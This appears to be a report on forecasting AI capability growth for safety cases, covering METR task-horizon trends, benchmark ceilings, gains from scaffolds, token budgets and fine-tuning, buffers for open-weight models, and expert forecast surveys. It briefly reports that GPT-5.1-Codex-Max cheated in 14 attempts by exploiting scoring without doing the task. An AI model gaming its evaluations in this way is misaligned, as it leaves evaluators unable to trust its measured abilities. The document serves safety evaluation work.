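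A trend break may have started at about the time METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic covers progress since October 2025. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and thought that help from AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

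METR's two examples did not include this cause, which weakens the original argument. METR used a steady trend to argue that AI would not speed up AI research dramatically, but the trend stays steady only if AI isn't already speeding up research. The effect may be small over six months, but it could determine the conclusion over two years.

### Which growth rate?

About ten weeks after the assessment, METR re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the 50% task horizon, with 95% confidence intervals where METR calculated them.

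| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and carried over their old values.

We can apply METR's formula to each of these rates, starting from 2.7 hours and running for 207 days. The horizon in April 2026 is then 5.4 hours with a doubling time of seven months, 8.1 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, and 13.5 hours with one of 89 days.

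The last figure is within a few minutes of METR's 97.5th percentile. Someone who considered the data since 2024 the best guide would have used 13.5 hours as the central scenario and looked for a higher upper bound. The same growth rate with a starting horizon of 350 minutes gives an April value of about 29 hours.

METR could not have used the 89-day figure in November, but it already had signs of faster growth. It compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with both the seven-month trend and a more recent four-month trend. The model fell between the two and within the confidence interval of each. Extrapolating the four-month trend would have given a time horizon of nearly 9 hours by April.

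Part of the change between the two columns comes from changes to the tasks. METR removed 15, added 73 and revised 53 others, bringing the total to 228. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend steeper, even if the models haven't changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considered the new set an improvement overall.

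The change also makes the November bound hard to compare with later measurements. The estimate rose by 29% for OpenAI's o3 and by 55% for GPT-5. If the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had risen by an amount in that range, the starting point would be 3.5 to 4.2 hours, and doubling every 89 days would give 17 to 21 hours by April. A developer who sets a bound in hours should therefore specify which version of the test it refers to.

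There are reasonable arguments for both the slow rate and the fast one. The long series has more data and is less sensitive to a few recent models. METR's tracking page reports that, for models up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date), so METR had some basis for assuming a constant rate. The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is another reason for caution about fast growth, because models crossed it after 2023 and a modest gain in ability there could add a lot to the measured horizon.

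But growth didn't slow after models passed the easy stretch below 30 minutes. On the enlarged task set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November, which is a doubling time of a little under four months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides independent but limited support for the faster rate. Epoch found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can therefore use reinforcement learning. Progress on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, had not accelerated in the same way, though Epoch had too little early data to be sure. The faster rate is therefore better supported for writing software than for tasks such as planning a laboratory experiment.

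*METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January update, estimated that time horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling time of 110 days, while METR's doubling time of 89 days would be seventeenfold growth a year. The post predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending and companies could no longer increase it so quickly.

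A developer who expects that slowdown can reasonably use a seven-month doubling time for the central scenario. But the upper bound has to allow for the faster rate, which is clearly credible because it has already held for two years. It also has to include the uncertainty about the starting point. METR's procedure included that uncertainty but drew its growth rates from several years of slower progress.

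### How the bound fared

The bound held for the OpenAI models that can be checked on METR's chart. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a task horizon of 12 hours (METR's exact estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes), twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's horizon was therefore about six hours, well below the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR added GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, and since Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead, GPT-5.3-Codex must also have been below 12 hours.

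GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a time horizon of six hours, already longer than the 5.4 hours that the seven-month trend predicted for April 2026. The enlarged task set may account for some of the excess. Even so, a company that had planned around the seven-month trend would have been wrong within weeks, whereas METR's bound still held.

METR's claim also covered models that OpenAI had developed but not released. No outsider has published measurements of those models for the period, so this part of the forecast remains untested.

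Models from other companies came closer to the bound or passed it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours. That is below the April value, but METR's curve was lower in February, and interpolating between its two ends gives about 10 hours at most for early that month. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Its central value was between 13 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours, but given the wide interval, the model's true horizon could have been well below or far above that range.

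None of this refutes METR, which estimated growth from OpenAI's models and drew conclusions only about OpenAI. But a regulator who had used METR's 13 hours 25 minutes as an upper bound for the whole industry would have been wrong in less than six months. A bound for several companies has to be higher than a bound for one of them, because it fails as soon as any company exceeds it.

People who work with these measurements every day also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who had joined METR, starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours and notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She wrote that her month-old software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours in May.

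METR's newest values date from 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, states that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this is far above the old trend. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, 288 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Over that time, a seven-month doubling time would raise the task horizon from 2.7 hours to about 7. An 89-day doubling time would raise it to about 25 hours, or 40 with METR's 60-day allowance.

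GPT-6 Astra falls outside the six months that METR's November bound covered, so it doesn't count against that bound. But it shows the risk of extending such a bound to a longer period, because the 20-hour figure would have been too low well before the end of a one-year design horizon. The comparison is rough, since METR had changed its tasks again and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

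### When the test runs out of hard tasks

To estimate a 50% task horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Once a model passes nearly every task, a horizon of 15 hours and one of 60 hours fit the results almost equally well. The upper end of the confidence interval, which a safety case needs, then rises sharply while the lower end changes little.

In November 2025, METR estimated how high a time horizon its tasks could measure. It constructed a "composite" agent that did as well on each task as the best AI METR had tested on that task, which no real model could match in a single attempt per task. The composite agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR excluded seven tasks that seemed faulty. METR was confident that the test could still measure GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But its forecast went up to 20 hours, which was longer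 than even the composite agent's horizon, so METR would have needed harder tasks to find out whether the bound had failed.

Small scoring decisions also matter more near the top. METR found 14 attempts in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated by exploiting the scoring without doing the task, and counted them as failures. Counting them as successes raises the model's horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. Also leaving out the seven faulty tasks raises it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours. METR had good reasons for its scoring, and leaving out the faulty tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion. Tests with other scaffolds and larger computing budgets didn't change METR's conclusion. But if the April forecast rises in proportion to the starting value, starting from 5 hours 15 minutes gives a forecast of about 26 hours, which is above the bound.

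Enlarging the task set in January 2026 narrowed the uncertainty interval for a while. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, only five of the 31 long tasks had a measured human time, and the rest relied on estimates.

Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR insisted "extremely noisy" was meant literally. In March METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a statistical setting that stops fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. In May, when it added Mythos Preview, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't consider them robust. METR therefore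 had no dependable measurement for the first OpenAI models that might have tested a 20-hour bound.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Two people would have to attempt each task to establish how long it takes, which would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizon would grow from 16 to 32 hours before many organisations could hire the specialists.

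Measuring the horizon at a higher success rate postpones the problem. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the existing tasks still have plenty of headroom at 80% or 95% success. He also thinks 50% is too low a bar for reliable work. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, which METR's tasks can measure much more easily. A safety case could use the 80% horizon for a harm that requires sustained reliability, such as rogue replication, but it would be the wrong choice for a harm that needs only one success. An attacker who can try a task three times, with an independent 50% chance each time, succeeds at least once in seven cases out of eight.

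METR has also tried a measure that doesn't rely on passing or failing tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below this budget. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per attempt, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

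The expenditure horizon is closer to the first of METR's two dangers than software tasks are, and it has no fixed list of tasks for a strong model to exhaust. But the cost of the human work is very uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. One contest is also weak evidence for a claim about AI research in general. The expenditure horizon might be most useful as a second measurement alongside the task horizon. If it jumped while the task horizon was stuck at its ceiling, a developer would know that its old bound needed review.

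### The same problem in hacking

Britain's AISI similarly revised its estimate for cyber tasks. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, then shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models exceeded the revised trend as well.

Suppose a safety case relies on an inability argument about hacking, and the argument fails once the model's cyber task horizon is four times its present level, which takes two doublings. The developer has 16 months on the first estimate and just over 9 on the second. A twelve-month design horizon that looked cautious under the first estimate would be too long under the second, even though the assessed model had not changed. The developer would discover this in time only if its review triggers included a change in the estimated doubling time as well as a high score on a retest.

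## Experiments on how much a fixed model can gain

A safety case for one released model needs an estimate of how much post-deployment enhancements could improve it, rather than a forecast of the models that will replace it. Experiments can measure these gains, but the results are hard to compare. If a new prompt adds ten points on a maths test and a search tool adds eight on a quiz, it isn't obvious which improves the model more.

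In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring improvements in a common unit, the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain.

### Converting gains into training compute

Researchers start with a model trained with compute C, add the enhancement, and measure the new score. They then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

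Toolformer, for example, is a language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning added roughly a thousandth of that. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had no tools, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or 20 times as many, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation the gain was 1, which means no improvement, even though one of Toolformer's tools was a translator.

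Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5 on at least one test, and many had gains above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step produced gains above 9 on several tests. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some techniques made each answer 100 or 200 times more expensive to produce.

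These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have reported the most flattering tests. A huge gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. One of their estimates was 1.2 million, and they thought some of their figures were implausibly high. They often couldn't calculate a gain for agent software, because a bare language model can't do an agent's tasks at all. This gap matters for a safety case because turning a chatbot into an agent may be the most important enhancement.

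The survey shows that a small amount of extra training can have a large effect. Google's Minerva model was trained further on scientific papers, using about 10% of the original compute. This improved its results on the hardest maths tests by more than a 67-fold increase in training compute would have, and on easier tests by as much as about a 5-fold increase would have. A buffer that allows for 10% more training, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, could therefore cover a very large change in one narrow skill.

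A compute-equivalent gain measures the size of an improvement, not how quickly people find it. Davidson and colleagues left the rate of improvement to future work and noted that knowing it would help in designing safety buffers.

### Larger budgets for the same model

The simplest enhancement is to let a model work longer. Evaluators measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and usually stop a test after a fixed number. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra tokens rarely changed the results until late 2025, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and the security company Irregular then found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens on hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50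 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so almost any attacker could afford one.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14, a roughly sevenfold gain. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On longer simulated attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get them.

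Extra tokens help more on some kinds of task than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. When they raised the token budgets, they also replaced old parts of long conversations with summaries and let models submit up to 999 answers. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on research-level mathematics, difficult academic questions and some software tasks. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within the usual budget. Newer models generally gained more than older ones.

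AISI thinks that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. That makes tests with a low token limit particularly bad at measuring hacking ability. However, the models in the hacking experiments received automatic confirmation when they succeeded, and real defenders may shut out an intruder after a few failed attempts.

### Three cases that seem to disagree

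The largest recent change in score came from switching the harness, the software that shows a model each state of a game and carries out its moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The first harness is deliberately plain and the same for every company's models. It passes on only the notes the model saves. The second uses OpenAI's context features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise older material when the conversation gets long. The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, but this explains very little of the gap. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% on the first harness and 98.6% on the second. With reasoning effort set to none,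 it still scored 96.7% on the second.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own test of Astra.

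Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the plain harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's own coverage had made this mistake. On the plain harness, the old model scored 7.8% and the new one scored 62.7%. Only the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% shows what someone could gain from a model that had already been released.

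In the second case, the model itself changed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a version saved after further development, had completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

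Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still have had six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The second simulation makes luck a less likely explanation. AISI did not report what Anthropic had changed, so the result doesn't show how much an outsider could achieve with light fine-tuning. Still, the improvement shows that a product name is a poor way to define what a safety case covers. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to outside partners.

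The third case, by contrast, seems to show limited gains. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried two other scaffolds, OpenAI's own Codex software and a simple one that summarised older material automatically. Both appeared to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, although METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks.

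### Why the results differ

METR and ARC Prize started from different baselines. METR had refined its usual scaffold over many rounds, so there may have been little left to gain. ARC Prize's plain harness leaves out features that OpenAI's models normally have, so restoring them helped a lot. Summarising old material was among the changes that improved results in ARC Prize's test, but it was also part of a scaffold that performed worse in METR's, which suggests that the details of a feature matter more than its name.

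METR estimated the model's task horizon at under an hour with the Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own. If the two task sets are comparable, switching from Codex to METR's scaffold would have lengthened the task horizon by a factor of more than 2.7, so the result doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant. A safety test run on a developer's standard product software may therefore miss a large gain that outsiders could soon find.

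The disagreement over tokens is harder to settle. METR tested software tasks and AISI tested hacking, and AISI acknowledged that METR's results might mean some software tasks don't benefit from very large token budgets. But McFadyen and colleagues later found continued gains on one software benchmark. Their models could submit many answers, and in half of the runs received feedback on whether each answer was right. A model without that feedback may treat the task as finished and stop, however many tokens remain. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, poor handling of long conversations and few chances to revise can make performance level off early. METR's model also got less done per token than usual, because the interface METR used for it made the scaffold use more tokens on each action.

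A developer can reasonably use METR's result to argue that a particular model had little to gain from a few specific changes in late 2025. The ARC-AGI-3 result is better evidence of how badly a test can understate a model's ability, though it doesn't show that a better harness would help as much with hacking or biology. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room to measure further gains.

None of these experiments followed one set of weights for a year while outsiders improved the tools around it. They measure how much a change of set-up matters, but a safety case also needs an estimate of how quickly people will make such changes. The figures from Davidson and colleagues on fine-tuning by outsiders are still useful, but they come from models released in 2023 or earlier.

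### What a capability test can support

The hacking template by Goemans and colleagues describes how evaluators can show that they got the most out of a model. They improve their prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning over several rounds on a separate set of practice tasks. They continue until they see no more avoidable failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no other method that would predictably bring a large improvement. Independent reviewers then check the records. The effort required depends on the threat, so a model that might help a government hacking team needs more thorough testing than one that might help an amateur.

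Diminishing returns can mislead evaluators who vary only one thing. On the plain ARC-AGI-3 harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort through its three highest settings gave scores of 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7%. A different harness would have raised the score almost to 100%, so an evaluator who saw only those three scores might have wrongly concluded that the model was approaching its limit. The stopping rule should therefore apply separately to budgets, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, and then to the best combination of them.

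Goemans and colleagues require conservative thresholds and monitoring of similar models, as well as procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline quickly. They propose these procedures to address the risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but a developer could also use them when someone publishes a much better scaffold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and testing methods improve. Davidson and colleagues recommended the same reading in 2023. A lower bound can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but a developer making an inability argument must add an allowance for these improvements before using the test to show that a model is safe.

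OpenAI says that it includes safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It gives the example of treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

### Building a buffer

Before forecasting anything, the developer should correct its test by using the best available scaffold and the largest budget that the relevant attacker could afford. If an attacker can already buy a 50-million-token run for $10, today's measurement should include the gain from that larger budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the developer needs a further allowance for the gains it hasn't measured.

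The buffer then covers improvements that people could make before the next review. Suppose the corrected test gives a model an 80% task horizon of 4 hours for hacking, and the inability argument fails at 40 hours. The model can gain a factor of 10 before the argument fails. These limits and the assumptions about the coming year are invented, but AISI's data can help with one part of the calculation. AISI found that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours when its budget grew 20-fold. That is a sixfold gain, so the horizon grew roughly as the budget raised to the power 0.6:

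20^0.6 ≈ 6.

If tokens become five times cheaper over the year, the same money buys five times as many. The horizon would then grow by a factor of 5^0.6, or about 2.6, provided the relationship continues beyond the tested range. Suppose better scaffolds also double the horizon and light fine-tuning multiplies it by 1.5. The combined gain is 2.6 × 2 × 1.5, or about 8, which is just within the limit. If better scaffolds triple the horizon instead, the combined gain is about 12 and the argument fails.

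Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns, so multiplying the factors may overstate the total. But the calculation leaves out any technique not yet invented. It also assumes that gains on the test carry over to real attacks, which the developer would have to justify separately.

The scaffold factor has the least evidence behind it, but a developer could measure it by testing a model released a year ago. The developer would run the same tasks with the best tools from that time and then with the best tools available now, keeping the token budget and the weights the same. The difference in performance would be one year's gain from better tools. Repeating this for several old models would give a typical gain for the central scenario and a larger one for the upper bound. The upper bound should be raised further because newer models tend to benefit more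 from enhancements than older ones.

A developer can also build a buffer into the scoring. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. This rule is easy to apply, but the developer would still need to measure how quickly old models improved to know how many months of improvement the buffer covers.

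### Why open weights need a longer buffer

For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the buffer has to cover the time until the next review and the time needed to act on a bad result. The developer can monitor how people use the model, limit how often they call it, remove risky features and, if necessary, take it offline. Davidson and colleagues suggest that monitoring could reduce the need for a safety buffer.

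None of those measures works on downloaded copies, which other people can run for as long as they can pay for the hardware. The buffer must therefore cover the whole period in which the model could still add to the harm, perhaps until more capable open models make it irrelevant.

In the invented example, an eightfold gain in one year would become a 512-fold gain over three years if it continued at the same rate. Progress would probably slow down, since some techniques can improve a model only once. But Davidson and colleagues left open whether the total gain has a ceiling, so a developer can't assume that the gains will stop in time. A developer who wants to use an inability argument to justify publishing weights should therefore show that the model is very far below the dangerous level, even after serious attempts to fine-tune it for the harm in question.

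## Expert forecasts and published scenario sets

Developers can measure their models and extrapolate the trend, but no measurement can establish whether the trend will continue, so developers and governments also rely on people's judgement. A panel of forecasters can provide a number, such as the task horizon that its median member expects by December, or one that its members think progress has only a 10% chance of exceeding. An institution can publish a storyline, usually as part of a set, that describes one way AI might develop over several years. Unlike a panel's number, most storylines have no probability attached, which makes it harder to decide which of them a safety case must withstand.

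### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel's experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts appear to take the surveys seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

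In one question, respondents forecast the longest 80% task horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. The record had already risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December. The remaining gap was 18 minutes, which would close in about four weeks at a doubling time of seven months.

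The panel's answers about longer tasks imply a sudden slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in eight months means doubling about every seven months. Yet the median expert didn't expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, which allows at least three years for slightly more than one further doubling. (The median superforecaster's answer was 2028, and the public's was 2037.) The two expert medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert holds both views. But a developer who used both numbers in a safety case would still be assuming the slowdown.

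An earlier wave of the survey, in November and December 2025, produced a clearer forecasting error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the difficult programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a wide margin.

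The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a note under the institute's post, the set had 15 problems, so the experts expected about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but these were different problems, so together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to what AI could already do. The forecast was still a bad one for anyone who had used 14% as an upper limit.

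### What "AGI by 2050" means

People often quote the panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single year, 2050. The institute counts a commercially available system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

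The institute first asked how likely it was that more than half of the LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, *assuming that it does*. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

So 2050 is not the year by which the experts give AGI an even chance. To remove the condition, multiply each probability by 0.8:

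- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

For an even chance overall, the conditional probability must reach 62.5%, which interpolation between the last two dates puts in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it treats the medians of several answers as if they came from one person.

The question also combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. A panelist might expect the technology to arrive in 2045 but doubt that most colleagues would admit it had. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticised an earlier LEAP question that asked respondents to predict other panelists' answers, and argued that many respondents had probably misread it. The institute corrected the wording in its documents but maintained that its main findings stood. The blogger recommended asking directly about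 the probability of progress, and separately for predictions the institute could score.

A forecast date for AGI is of little use to a safety case with a design horizon of a year or two, because a model could help someone attack a power grid long before it outperforms the best professionals in every office job.

### Errors in both directions

Other groups' forecasting records are more mixed than LEAP's, so the LEAP misses don't by themselves justify a developer raising every expert forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people with outcomes by the end of the year.

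| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
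| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, were hardly sceptical about AI, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They overestimated progress in fixing software, predicted progress in mathematics almost exactly, and underestimated hacking by 20 points. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. One event can't show that 30% was wrong, but the forecasters leaned too low on both hacking and weapons, where developers most need an upper bound.

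Some forecasters justified their Cybench forecasts poorly, describing the test as hard without extrapolating the scores that models were already getting. Others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores. That is a forecast of what companies will publish, which a developer should be careful not to mistake for a forecast of what models can do.

Experts who follow the data closely also revise their forecasts a lot. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo 2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, which left them two years apart even though they had discussed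 the same evidence.

Part of the change came from new measurements. METR had enlarged its task set, newer models had done well on it, and the two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. But Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and so lowered the 80% task horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

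In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again and changed the modelling behind them. Its subtitle was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", since the group had moved its dates later in the past.

AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have also moved both earlier and later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, that the site's forecasts shortened from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. By July 2026, the site's date for the first general AI system was October 2032, roughly two years later than RAND's figure implies.

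Forecasts from large surveys are no more stable. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. Rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so such surveys are too imprecise for choosing between design horizons of 12 and 18 months.

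### What the upper quantiles add

Progress has an even chance of exceeding any one median forecast, and the risk grows when a safety case relies on several. With three independent medians, one each for hacking, biology and autonomy, there would be a seven in eight chance of progress exceeding at least one. In practice, progress would tend to exceed the three together, so the chance would be lower, but it couldn't be below one half.

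*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% task horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. If the newest models can finish tasks that take a person a working week (about 40 hours), as The Information has reported, the outcome is close to the 80th percentile. The median would then have been too low as an upper bound, and the 80th percentile would have left almost no margin.

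A developer can use her three points to estimate a more cautious bound. They roughly fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. The 80th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.84 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation σ is

σ = ln(40/24) / 0.84 ≈ 0.61.

The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median on a log scale, which gives 24 × e^(1.645 × 0.61), or about 65 hours. If she judged her uncertainty correctly, a safety argument that was valid up to 65 hours would have a 1 in 20 chance of failing.

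That covers one person's uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half the spread in its forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. Suppose other forecasters' medians were scattered around hers as widely as her own uncertainty. The two variances would add, so the combined standard deviation would be √2 times larger, and the 95th percentile would rise from about 65 hours to nearly 100.

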